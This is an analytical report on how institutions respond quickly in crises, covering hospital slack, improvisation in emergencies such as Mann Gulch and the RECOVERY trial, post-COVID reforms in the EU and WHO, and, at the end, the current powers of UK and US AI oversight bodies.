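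### Mostly theory, with a few measurements

The best-known attempt to apply the theory of slack to hospitals in the pandemic is a conceptual paper by McHugh and Cross (2021), *The application of organizational slack to hospital system responsiveness*. They predict that, among groups of US hospitals, moderately centralized "hub-and-spoke" systems would respond best. In these systems, a large teaching hospital works with smaller hospitals nearby, so the group can move staff between sites and send each patient to a suitable one.

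Their main example is Northwell Health, a health system around New York City that increased its capacity by 50 percent in two weeks by putting beds in auditoriums and conference rooms. This fits the prediction, but they didn't compare Northwell with other systems or collect data to test their model. They also point out that no validated measure of slack exists, so hospitals often don't know whether they have enough until a crisis.

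Van de Baan and colleagues measured slack in Dutch hospitals using annual reports from 2017 to 2021, which gave them 342 yearly observations. Staff absence rose during COVID-19, but it rose less in hospitals with larger financial reserves or more room to borrow. Staff turnover was lower in hospitals with higher staffing, but only up to a point, beyond which it was higher again. Financially healthy hospitals may also have better managers, so the reserves may not explain the whole difference in absence.

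Their measure of absorbed slack, staff hours per patient day, is hard to interpret in a pandemic. When a hospital cancels operations, it has fewer patients, so the ratio can rise even if every nurse is exhausted.

Outside health care, *Exploring the role of organizational slack in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, 2021) found that the pandemic hurt the performance of US manufacturers less if they had more slack. Neither this study nor the one by van de Baan and colleagues measured how fast organizations responded. The evidence that slack protects organizations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them respond faster, which comes mainly from the queue model and individual cases.

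### Knowledge as slack

Research with no immediate use is also a kind of spare capacity. It helps institutions act fast because they can't buy years of research in a few weeks.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. On 16 March, 66 days later, a volunteer in Seattle received the first trial dose of a vaccine that Moderna had developed with the US National Institutes of Health. After SARS, going from genome to first trial dose had taken about 20 months.

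Much of the difficult work was already done. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A good vaccine needs to show the immune system the original shape. Researchers working on MERS had found two small changes that hold the spike in that shape, and they could make the same changes to the new virus's spike. Moderna also had a method of making vaccines from messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for a protein, so it could reuse the method with a new sequence, and the design was ready within days.

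Stored knowledge shortened only part of the process. Another nine months passed before US regulators authorized the vaccine, mostly because researchers still had to test it on tens of thousands of people. Researchers were also lucky that the new virus belonged to a family they had studied. The work on MERS would have helped much less against a virus from an unfamiliar family.

Medical research can have spare capacity too. Summers and Suntharalingam attribute the UK's leading role in COVID-19 research to more than a decade of investment in research infrastructure, and to existing programmes that could switch to the new disease. This helps explain how the RECOVERY trial got results by June.

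Maintaining knowledge costs less than keeping hospital wards empty, but funders neglect both between outbreaks. A Texas group led by Peter Hotez had a SARS vaccine candidate ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find the money to run them.

### When spare capacity makes leaders wait

Spare capacity can also slow a response if it makes leaders feel safe, which may be part of why countries with stronger health systems tended to impose restrictions later.

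Extra hospital beds provide little extra time when patient numbers are growing fast. Suppose one country has two and a half times as many free beds per person as another, and patient numbers double every three days in both. Its beds fill up only about four days later. If its leaders wait five days longer to act because they feel safe, they lose the whole advantage. If patient numbers doubled every two weeks instead, the same beds would provide more than 18 extra days. Spare beds are therefore much more valuable once other measures have slowed the epidemic.

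The number of free beds also lags behind the spread of infection. If patients reach intensive care 12 days after infection, and infections double every three days, infections have grown 16-fold by the time those patients arrive. A country with COVID-19 patients in 5 percent of its beds may already have enough infections to fill 80 percent of them.

The UK case suggests that leaders can feel safe even when they have little slack. Helen MacNamara, then a senior official in the Cabinet Office, told the Inquiry that she and her colleagues "kept being told that the NHS capacity was elastic". She realized only later that this meant staff working themselves to exhaustion.

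England's statistics made this mistake easier. They gave occupancy as a share of the expanded number of beds, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used the number of beds before the pandemic. On 23 January 2021, patients filled 5,509 of England's 6,305 intensive care beds, or 87 percent. Occupancy was 151 percent when measured against the 3,654 beds of a year earlier.

Germany had far more beds than the UK and still moved slightly earlier. It first limited large events on 10 March, six days before the UK's first restrictions, and announced nationwide contact restrictions on 22 March, one day before the UK announced its lockdown. Ample capacity therefore doesn't have to cause delay. Governments can reduce the risk that it does by basing decisions about restrictions on how fast infections are growing, and by reporting occupancy as a share of the beds they can staff normally.

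### Which slack to keep

Spare capacity makes most sense for things that would take too long to create during a crisis. The times below are rough judgments based on the COVID-19 cases.

| Slack | What it speeds up | Time to create in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Almost any response that needs skilled work | Years |
| Research and trial networks | Finding tests, treatments and vaccines | Years |
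| Laboratories that can switch to a new test | Recognizing how far a threat has spread | Weeks, if trained staff and machines exist |
| Protective equipment and ventilators | Safe treatment from the first day | Weeks to months, at high prices |
| Money | Hiring and buying, if there is anyone to hire or anything to buy | Days for most rich governments |

Budget officials will find it easiest to cut spare capacity that sits unused between crises. Giving it **useful work that can wait** helps protect it. A unit that is 90 percent busy, with a third of that work postponable, can free up as much capacity as one that is 60 percent busy. Postponing some kinds of work harms people, though. Hallett describes people waiting in constant pain for hip replacements and some whose condition worsened until surgery was no longer possible. Training, routine research and audits are safer to postpone.

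Organizations can also share spare capacity. *To Uncertainty and Beyond* proposes this "collective slack" as a way to keep some flexibility without giving up efficiency. English hospitals made 68 transfers of critically ill patients because of a lack of capacity in the winter before the pandemic, and 2,152 the following winter. But moving seriously ill patients is risky, and sharing works poorly when every hospital is full at once.

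The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* sets out a third approach, making surge capacity visible. It recommends that governments publish their plans for expanding hospital capacity, review them every three years and test them in exercises. It also recommends that each hospital keep an up-to-date record of systems such as power and oxygen. A realistic exercise would also show whether hospitals have the staff the plan assumes.

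Tom Dolphin, who chairs the council of the British Medical Association, the UK doctors' union, argues that plans aren't enough because a health service can't scale up "when we're running at our limits all the time". He wants more staff in normal years (Tonkin, 2026, *'Almost superhuman' staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*). His argument fits the queue model, in which a unit at 95 percent utilization can take only about 5 percent more work, however good its plan. A surge plan therefore needs to set a **minimum reserve** of trained staff and require a public explanation if staffing falls below it. Finance ministries could still cut the reserve, but they would have to do it openly.

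## Improvising when the plan does not fit

Trained staff and spare equipment are useful even if the plan for using them is wrong, because people can find other uses for them. Most governments had to repurpose some of theirs in 2020, when the virus didn't behave as their pandemic plans assumed.

### Improvisation, bricolage and disorder

Improvisation means designing an action while carrying it out. It often goes together with bricolage, which means putting resources already at hand to new uses, but either can happen without the other. A hospital that follows an existing plan to turn operating theatres into intensive care wards is using bricolage without improvising. A minister who phones a car maker to order ventilators is improvising, but not with resources already at hand.

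Improvisation and disorder can look alike from outside. An improviser, though, has a goal, knows the materials, and changes course if something doesn't work. In disorder, people don't know what the others are doing, and nobody checks the results. Success can't be the test for telling them apart, because then improvisation would work by definition.

Emergency managers have mixed feelings about improvisation. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, a paper from the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, explains that improvising seems to suggest a failure to plan. It also cites the argument that an event that doesn't require improvisation probably isn't a disaster.

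### The fire at Mann Gulch

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organizational researcher Karl Weick relied on Norman Maclean's 1992 book *Young Men and Fire* to analyse a forest fire in Montana that killed 13 men.

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a fire they expected to control by ten the next morning. Their radio broke in the drop. A forest ranger joined them, and they set off towards the river. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming towards them. He turned the crew uphill, but 30-foot flames were gaining on them at about seven miles an hour. Dodge shouted for them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in front of them and told them to lie down in the area it had burned, where the main fire would have no fuel.

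Nobody joined him. The others ran for the ridge, and only two of them survived. Dodge lived by lying in the ashes.

Dodge had apparently invented the tactic on the spot. An 1827 novel describes something similar on the prairie, but there is no evidence that he knew it, and most of his experience was in timber, where the tactic wouldn't have worked. Weick suggests that Dodge combined things he did know. He knew that fires need fuel, and that Forest Service guidelines told crews to start a backfire if they could and to choose for themselves where the fire would hit them. Weick still finds the invention surprising, because people under pressure usually fall back on their most practised response, as the rest of the crew did when they ran.

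Weick gives two connected reasons why the men didn't follow Dodge, their foreman. They no longer understood the situation, because they had expected an easy fire and had seen Dodge stop to eat and a colleague take photographs. Their roles had also broken down. While Dodge ate, his deputy led the line instead of walking at the back, where he would normally repeat orders and check that everyone understood them. The men were spread out and barely knew each other. Weick argues that once Dodge told them to drop their tools, they stopped being a crew with a leader, and an order to walk into another fire sounded insane.

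Weick concludes that skill at improvising isn't enough. A group copes better if each member can mentally take over any role, and if people doubt their own knowledge without being paralysed by it. They also need to trust each other's reports, report honestly and respect their own judgment. Weick thinks the crew might have copied Dodge without understanding him if there had been more trust, but they didn't know him and had no time to get to know him.

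This account is plausible but hard to test, because Maclean interviewed the two surviving crew members almost 30 years later and Dodge had died in the 1950s. Noise and smoke alone may explain why some of the men didn't obey. Their doubts were also reasonable, since lighting a fire on someone's escape route usually endangers them. Trust would have helped only because Dodge happened to be right. Weick doesn't recommend plain obedience, though. He also discusses the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, where a copilot suspected that another plane was in the way but said nothing as his captain began to take off.

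### New York after the September 11 attacks

James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, disaster researchers at the University of Delaware, travelled to New York days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They spent two months in an emergency operations center watching how agencies improvised and coordinated, according to a 2016 report by Delaware Public Media. The city's original center had been in 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed on the afternoon of the attacks, so staff set up a new one on a Hudson River pier.

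After the September 11 attacks, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people out of Manhattan within hours, although nobody had planned an evacuation on that scale. Kendra attributes this to people breaking the disaster into "bite-size chunks". A captain didn't need to understand the attacks to see people waiting at the waterfront and pick them up.

This may be why the boat crews succeeded and Dodge failed to persuade anyone. The overall operation was new, but each captain's part in it was familiar. Dodge asked his men to do something both new to them and frightening.

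In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf describe planning as the backbone of a response and say creativity helps people adapt. An earlier paper, *Creativity in Emergency Response After The World Trade Center Attack*, says that creativity also makes a response less predictable and can cause tension within an organization. It is harder for a coordinator to support a team without knowing what the team will do next.

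### What managers reported during COVID-19

*Insights from local government managers* (Barbera, Dom and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of three COVID-19 studies on this subject. It surveyed 590 managers in France, Germany, Italy and the UK between December 2020 and April 2021 about their municipality, its capacity for bricolage (improvising with the resources at hand) and its response to the crisis. The survey distinguished adaptive responses, such as changing work processes or how services reach people, from regressive ones, which reduced or eliminated services.

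Managers who rated their organization higher on bricolage reported more adaptation, after controlling for finances, critical thinking and how they perceived the crisis. The difference was small. A manager one standard deviation higher on bricolage reported about 0.11 points more adaptation on a five-point scale (standardized coefficient 0.16). Bricolage had no significant direct link to service cuts.

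Managers who felt more threatened reported more cuts but also more adaptation, which doesn't fit a simple version of threat rigidity. Those with healthier finances felt less threatened, and this lower sense of threat was linked to slightly less adaptation, another hint that reserves can make an organization complacent.

Barbera and colleagues point out that their data can't establish causes. Each manager described both the organization's abilities and its responses at a single point in time, so someone proud of their municipality might rate both highly. Only about a fifth of the eligible municipalities responded, and the survey didn't measure speed.

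Micacchi, Cucciniello and colleagues (2025) studied **robust governance**, which combines stable structures with the ability to adapt and innovate. They compared the vaccination campaigns of six Italian regions from December 2020 to June 2021, using 43 interviews, 968 news articles and official documents. *To face crises, public administrations must learn to balance order and disorder*, a summary from the business school SDA Bocconi, reports that the most effective regions set up temporary control rooms linking central leaders to local staff. These regions issued formal decrees but also coordinated through WhatsApp and video calls, and their leaders encouraged people at all levels to experiment.

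The researchers assessed adaptation and innovation partly from participants' perceptions and partly by counting references to standard practices and creative solutions. This is a good way to learn how a control room works, but it provides weaker evidence that control rooms sped up vaccination. All six regions mixed formal and informal communication, so the mix alone can't explain why some did better than others.

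Danish municipalities also adapted existing structures. *Crisis Management as Strategic Coping* (Klausen, 2024) draws on six case studies, with interviews from politicians down to frontline employees. Every municipality activated its mandatory emergency plan on 11 March 2020. These plans covered events like natural disasters and pollution but not pandemics, and every municipality changed its plan. Managers bent old rules, took over each other's responsibilities and worked across departments. Orders still came down through the hierarchy, often as detailed action cards, but local staff had to decide how to apply them.

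The interviewees found reopening harder than closing. A school can close on a single order, but before it reopens, someone has to work out how each group of children can return safely. When Ukrainian refugees arrived in 2022, managers felt the pandemic had trained them to adjust.

Klausen concludes that the municipalities passed the test. But much of his evidence comes from the people who ran the response, and Denmark's high level of trust may have made bending the rules easier. Like the other two studies, his shows what managers believed had helped and doesn't compare their organizations' response times with those of less flexible ones.

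### How the RECOVERY trial started in nine days

The UK's RECOVERY trial provides firmer evidence, because its dates and deaths were recorded. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford, wanted to test treatments before British hospitals filled up. They began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and submitted it for approval on 13 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). The first patient joined on 19 March, nine days after the draft was complete. Richard Haynes, one of the trial's doctors, told The Biomedical Scientist that a year or 18 months would be normal (*Which drugs work*).

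The team could move this fast because it reused so much.

| Part of the trial | What already existed | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | ISIS-2, a large, simple heart attack trial from the 1980s, and Horby's drug trials in Wuhan in early 2020 | Kept the work small enough for busy wards |
| People | Two Oxford trials units and a national network that supports research in hospitals | Moved staff from other projects and recruited in 176 hospitals |
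| Consent | Rules that let an independent doctor act as legal representative for a patient unable to consent | Cut the information sheet to two or three pages |
| Data | National health records and registries | Asked staff for a one-page form at the start and another at the end, and took much of the rest from records |
| Treatments | Drugs with known safety profiles | Assigned them at random and added others later |

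*Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial eventually linked its patients to more than 40 national datasets. This let researchers follow patients between hospitals without asking the wards for more information.

Other parts were new. Three developers built the first version of the main software in 72 hours, according to Oxford Population Health, the department that coordinated the trial. The UK's chief medical officers declared the trial a national priority, so ethics committees and regulators reviewed it immediately. Nobody knew how many patients there would be, and the initial target was "as many as possible".

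On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the team announced that dexamethasone saves lives. In the final results, reported in *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020), 22.9 percent of patients who received the steroid died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of those who had usual care. The benefit was largest for patients on ventilators. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, 23.3 percent died with the drug and 26.2 percent without it. Patients who needed neither showed no benefit. In that group, 17.8 percent died with the drug and 14.0 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance but might also indicate harm.

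A few hospitals trying the drug on their own could easily have missed this. With 200 patients in each group, chance would typically shift the difference in death rates by about 4 percentage points, more than the overall benefit of 2.8 points. RECOVERY's comparison had 6,425 patients, which reduced the typical error to about 1.1 points.

Wise and Coombes (2020), in *The inside story of the RECOVERY trial*, report complaints that the team announced its dexamethasone results by press release about a week before publishing the data. Landray replied that the result was too important to hold back. Blood clot specialists who had applied in April to test anticoagulants were told that their proposal was a low priority, although another trial later took up the question. RECOVERY was fast partly because it was given priority over other projects, which is not possible for every project.

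### How improvisation goes wrong

Improvisers often use untested fixes. Ray Sheridan, a hospital doctor in Exeter, told Wise and Coombes that without the RECOVERY trial, some consultants would have given steroids and others hydroxychloroquine, and nobody would have learned anything. Doctors in the trial also gave unproven drugs, but they assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths, so they could find out which ones worked.

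**Lost records** are another problem. In autumn 2020, Public Health England transferred laboratory results in an old Excel file format that could hold only about 65,000 rows. The process left out any rows beyond that limit, and 15,841 positive cases reached contact tracers late. The familiar software had been a quick solution, but nobody had checked what would happen when cases rose. Informal messages create a similar risk. A WhatsApp group can settle a question in minutes, but a reviewer may later be unable to find out who decided what.

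Local discretion can lead to **unequal treatment**. Some hospitals enrolled 80 percent of their COVID-19 patients in RECOVERY and others only 3 percent, so a patient's chance of taking part depended heavily on where they lived. Family visiting rules can also vary between care homes when each manager sets their own. Some variation is useful because local conditions differ, but people in similar situations may reasonably object to different rules.

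Improvising also tires people out. Klausen found frustration and some burnout among Danish municipal staff after two years. Ed Juszczak, who helped run the RECOVERY trial, said his colleagues had been working around the clock and couldn't have kept it up for long.

### Planning to improvise

Institutions can prepare the people, permissions and checks they will need to improvise without specifying in advance what they will do. RECOVERY's protocol fixed the random assignment of patients, the main outcome and the secrecy of interim results, but allowed the treatments and the number of patients to change. The fixed parts made it possible to detect mistakes in the parts that could change.

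Developing **skilled people** takes the longest. They need to know their materials well enough to see other uses for them, and to know their colleagues before the crisis. Exercises can help if they remove something the plan depends on, such as the leader or the data system, and make people swap roles. Staff can also practise speaking bluntly. Weick cites air-crash research which found that copilots softened their warnings, and that captains were less likely to act on softened ones.

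**Permission to depart from rules** should be written down, or cautious staff will wait for approval while bold staff ignore the rules altogether. It could list which procedures managers may set aside, for how long, and which they must always follow, such as consent and record-keeping. Klausen advises managers to bend rules, but also to make sure they have a political mandate. More freedom can make it harder to respond at scale. Weick contrasts US Park Service firefighters, who could decide for themselves when to go to a fire, with the more regimented Forest Service, which could mobilize far more people and equipment.

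**Fast review** limits the damage from bad ideas. The RECOVERY trial's independent monitoring committee met every two weeks at first, while such committees normally meet every six to twelve months. Similarly, an agency could keep a short log of each departure from the rules, with the reason, the person responsible and a date for checking the result. On that date, the reviewer would stop the new practice, extend it or make it standard.

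Preparation can also make improvisation harder, because people under threat tend to fall back on the response they have rehearsed most, an effect called threat rigidity. Varied exercises should reduce this risk, though none of these studies tested whether such exercises make a real response faster.

A successful improvisation can become part of the next plan. After Mann Gulch, the Forest Service adopted the escape fire as a standard tactic, so later crews could recognize one.

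## Turning a crisis into lasting change

The Forest Service learned from the Mann Gulch disaster, but not every institution learns from disasters this way. South Korea changed its rules for authorizing tests after MERS, which helped it in 2020. Canada had advice from a commission on SARS, but Quebec's nurses still had to go to a tribunal over respirators. Political scientists have two well-known theories about when a shock leads to change.

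### Windows and punctuations

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. A crisis can open a window by making a problem hard to ignore, but someone still has to supply the solution. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Many of them have promoted the same proposal for years and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

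The second theory is punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change a lot at once. *Re-thinking the coronavirus pandemic as a policy punctuation* (Hogan, Howlett and Murphy, 2022) describes two reasons for the long periods of little change. Policymakers can handle only a few issues at a time, and the groups that dominate an issue can restrict debate and keep newcomers out. When an issue suddenly gets wide attention, those groups may lose control of it, and a large change can pass before policy settles again.

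The theories predict somewhat different things after a shock. If Kingdon is right, proposals that were already written should pass, even if they fit the crisis badly, and proposals that need years of work should miss their chance. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, most policies should barely change, while a few change dramatically and then keep their new form. Both theories are easier to apply afterwards than in advance. An analyst can say the window was open whenever a reform passes and had closed whenever one fails.

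### Do crises bring reform?

*From crisis to reform* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) argues that research doesn't support the crisis-reform thesis, the belief among many politicians and scholars that crises lead to renewal. According to this thesis, a disaster puts a whole society under stress, people lose faith in arrangements that had seemed to work, and reformers can then do what was impossible before. The paper cites a 2021 study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, which found that disasters rarely lead to changes even in disaster policy. Other studies suggest that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, though it can help bring reform about.

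Research on welfare states supports the same conclusion. Hogan and colleagues describe a study of four crises over 50 years in four countries, which found no fundamental change in any of them and suggests threat rigidity as the reason.

There are clear exceptions. After a flood in 1953, the Netherlands built a huge and expensive network of sea defences. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany quickly changed its energy policy, although the reactors were in Japan. The accident discredited a German pro-nuclear coalition that was already under attack.

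Boin and 't Hart think much depends on which account of the crisis people accept. If leaders convince the public that the cause lay outside their control, there is little reason to reform anything. If critics convince the public that the crisis exposed deeper faults, reform becomes easier to defend. Boin and 't Hart describe three paths that can follow:

- **Learning:** experts investigate calmly, and the government changes what failed. The Dutch sea defences came about in roughly this way.
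- **Blame:** politicians fight over who was at fault. Some propose reforms to escape blame, while others call for a return to how things were.
- **Exploitation:** leaders use their extra power and the sense of urgency to push through changes they have wanted for a long time.

They considered the second path the most likely after COVID-19, with some reforms happening almost by accident. The old order can also return if its defenders win the argument. A long crisis makes that argument harder for anyone to win, because each new wave of infections brings facts that don't fit the earlier account.

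The three paths are ideal types, and Boin and 't Hart don't claim to know how common each is. They also wrote during the pandemic. By late 2026, more evidence is available, at least on the largest international reforms.

### Europe's recovery fund and health powers

EU leaders agreed on a recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, on 21 July 2020, only 55 days after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it. The fund allowed the Commission to borrow €750 billion on behalf of all the members, to fund €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. During the eurozone debt crisis a decade earlier, Germany and other northern countries had rejected proposals for large-scale joint debt.

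The Commission could draw on earlier work when it designed the recovery fund. In 2018 it had proposed a €25 billion programme, most of it to pay countries for carrying out agreed reforms, and the main part of the fund works in a similar way. The Commission also had experience of borrowing on financial markets to lend to members in trouble. But every member state had to approve the new borrowing, so the Commission sold the first bonds only in June 2021, more than a year after proposing the fund.

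The fund was temporary. Countries had until 31 August 2026 to meet their targets, and the last payments are due by the end of 2026. Joint borrowing may outlast the fund, since in 2025 the EU approved up to €150 billion of it for defence, though only for loans.

The EU's new health emergency powers took longer. A 2013 decision had set up a committee of national health officials and a voluntary scheme for buying medicines together. The Commission proposed stronger rules in November 2020, and they took effect in December 2022. The Commission can now recognize a health emergency at EU level without waiting for WHO. The Council, which represents the member governments, can then activate a second set of powers to buy and monitor supplies of vaccines, medicines and equipment.

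Boin and Rhinard (2022), in *Crisis Management Performance and the European Union*, found that the EU acted faster in areas where it already had authority, and more slowly in public health, where its powers were weak. They rate the EU highly on how it mobilized resources, but note that there was very little public debate about decisions that greatly affected who pays and who benefits.

### The amended health regulations

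WHO's member states already had a legal text to amend, the International Health Regulations of 2005. They began negotiating amendments in 2022 and adopted them on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

The main change to the alarm system is a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the most dangerous global threats. An outbreak must already qualify as an international emergency before it can count as a pandemic emergency, so the new category wouldn't have helped WHO's expert committee agree any sooner in January 2020. The committee lacked an intermediate level of alarm, which a review of the Ebola response had recommended in 2016, and the new category doesn't provide one. WHO's recommendations also remain non-binding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

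The amendments did have a procedural advantage. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, explains that they bind every member state that doesn't reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, so governments that did nothing were included. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, and a few other countries also opted out, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health policy.

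### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty, has gone much more slowly. WHO's members set up a negotiating body in December 2021, almost two years after the alarm. The body needed 13 formal rounds to finish a text, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. In committee, 124 countries voted for the text, none against, and 11 abstained (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The World Health Assembly, in which all the members meet, adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

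That near-unanimity is misleading, because the negotiators had deferred the hardest question to an annex. The annex must set out how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what companies that use these to make vaccines, tests and drugs will give in return. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect, according to UN Geneva (2025), which also reports that US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ruled out taking part.

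WHO's framework for sharing flu viruses with pandemic potential, in place since 2011, offered a partial model. Under it, manufacturers promise vaccines, money or other benefits. But it covers only influenza, and nobody had a version for other pathogens that both sides would accept.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the dispute. African countries want access and benefits to have equal standing. They have proposed a "federated" system in which countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers must sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using either. Opponents argue that companies can often get a pathogen's genetic sequence anyway, so strict conditions would achieve little. Pakistan's delegation, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as having timely and lawful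 access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get back.

Both sides have a point about speed. The first tests and vaccines could come later if a laboratory must wait for a contract, but countries have less reason to send their samples promptly if they expect nothing in return.

In May 2026 the members extended the deadline for the annex by up to a year, with the option of a special session before the end of 2026 (WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). In November the co-chair of the talks reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The members are now aiming for May 2027.

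### What the four reforms suggest

| Reform | What existed before 2020 | Time from formal start to adoption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU recovery fund | A 2018 proposal to pay countries for reforms | 55 days to the leaders' agreement | Due to end its payments on 31 December |
| EU health emergency powers | A 2013 decision on warnings and joint purchasing | About two years | In force since December 2022 |
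| Amended health regulations | The 2005 regulations | About two years | In force since September 2025, but not for the US |
| Pandemic Agreement | A 2011 framework for flu viruses only | Almost three and a half years | Adopted, but not yet open for signature |

The order fits Kingdon's theory fairly well. The reforms that could build on an existing text or mechanism took effect, but the one that required negotiating a new deal is still unfinished almost seven years after the alarm was raised.

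But four cases can't show that preparation made some reforms faster. The EU had to get 27 governments to agree, while WHO had to work with more than 190. The recovery fund also responded to an ongoing economic collapse, whereas the other three reforms were for a future emergency, so leaders had much less reason to hurry over them. The health powers had a usable basis in law and still took two years, so a draft or an earlier law is not enough to make a reform fast.

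### Mostly faster, seldom different

Hogan and colleagues argue that COVID-19 changed the pace of policy more than its direction. They say a disruption can start a policy path, reinforce it, turn it in a new direction, clear obstacles from it, or end it. In their view, the pandemic was mainly "path clearing", meaning that it removed obstacles from paths that already existed.

The examples are mostly British and European. The UK's plan to replace its rail franchise system was widely accepted but repeatedly delayed until the pandemic sped it up. The National Health Service quickly carried out policies that had been advancing in small steps, and EU climate policy moved further in the direction it had already taken. In areas further from the crisis, the pandemic could slow reform because it took up the government's attention. It also exposed serious problems in how societies provide care, but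 the deeper reforms some feminist scholars had hoped for didn't follow.

This argument is a useful correction to the idea that COVID-19 transformed government, but it is hard to disprove because almost every reform has some predecessor. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that they were writing only 24 months into the pandemic, which is too early to tell temporary changes from lasting ones.

The recovery fund is a difficult case for them. Joint debt was an old idea, but EU policy wasn't moving towards it on this scale, and the main obstacle was opposition from powerful members. Kingdon's theory describes this better, since it requires only that a solution exists, not that governments have already started to adopt it.

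### Which changes lasted?

Nobody really knows whether the pandemic changed everyday public administration in lasting ways. Špaček, Navrátil and Špalková (2023), in *New development*, searched for research on how the pandemic had changed public administration and narrowed 355 records to 123 relevant articles, published up to June 2022.

Of the articles, 31 covered changes in processes, such as moving services online or relaxing deadlines, 26 covered technology, and 11 covered staff, including working from home. Only 4 dealt with organizational culture and 3 with structure. The articles barely examined whether any of these changes lasted. Špaček and colleagues conclude that digitalization sped up, but they also cite researchers who think it was largely quick fixes.

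The numbers for culture and structure may be small because these changed little, or only because researchers found them harder to study during lockdowns. About a third of the articles were theoretical. The Danish chief executives who wanted to keep their new forms of collaboration were expressing a hope, which isn't evidence that the collaboration lasted.

The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *The Coronavirus pandemic* cites the UK's rapid provision of emergency accommodation for people sleeping rough as a sign that the state could act radically and fast. In England, the official count of people sleeping rough on one autumn night fell from 4,266 in 2019 to 2,443 in 2021, but rose to 4,667 by 2024. The improvement didn't last, though the count doesn't show that the accommodation scheme failed, because rents and other pressures changed too.

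### Writing the proposal before the window opens

An early start makes a proposal more likely to be ready while the window for change is still open. Suppose the window has a 10 percent chance of closing each month. A proposal that needs three more months of work then has a 73 percent chance (0.9^3) of being ready in time, while one that needs two years has about an 8 percent chance (0.9^24). Real windows don't close at a steady rate, but the gap is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

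A proposal is ready if it has a legal text, a cost estimate and a known route to adoption. The route may matter as much as the text. Amendments to the health regulations bind governments unless they object, while governments have to ratify a new treaty one by one. Where an existing law can be amended to serve the purpose, that is probably the safer plan. Drafts also need regular updates to avoid becoming outdated, like the pandemic plans that were ten years old in 2020.

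The same urgency can also help a bad proposal become law. Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing unlimited rule by decree 19 days after the government declared an emergency. Boin and 't Hart warn that reformers also tend to learn too much from a single case. They fix whatever went wrong last time without checking whether the fix would help in a different crisis. Reformers also have to oversell their plans to get them through, and may antagonize the people who must later carry them out.

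Adopting a ready design can also mean adopting its weaknesses. The recovery fund pays countries for reaching agreed milestones instead of reimbursing what they spend. The 2018 proposal would have paid them the same way on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors found little information on the fund's results and none on the actual costs of what it had paid for. An ordinary legislative process might have caught this, but it would have taken longer.

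Officials can do much of that checking in normal times. They can publish a draft health law or AI emergency law and ask its likely opponents to criticize it. They can also test the draft against several different kinds of past crisis, and include a date on which the law expires unless legislators renew it. Publishing a draft gives opponents more time to organize. But the dispute over pathogen sharing suggests that a conflict over who pays and who benefits will still be there if negotiators postpone it, and may be harder to settle once people are less afraid.

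## How fast AI governance bodies can act today

Most public bodies that oversee advanced AI date from 2023 or later, and few have emergency powers of their own. Several incidents in 2026 show roughly how long it takes to notice a problem with an AI model, decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

### What each body can learn and order

The **UK AI Security Institute**, a research organization inside the government's technology department, tests models that companies choose to share. It helped look for ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The institute can warn ministers and publish its findings, but it can't stop a release.

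The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, part of the Commerce Department, is its US counterpart and also relies on voluntary access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that security agencies build a classified test of how well models can hack, and that developers may ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress to make the scheme compulsory.

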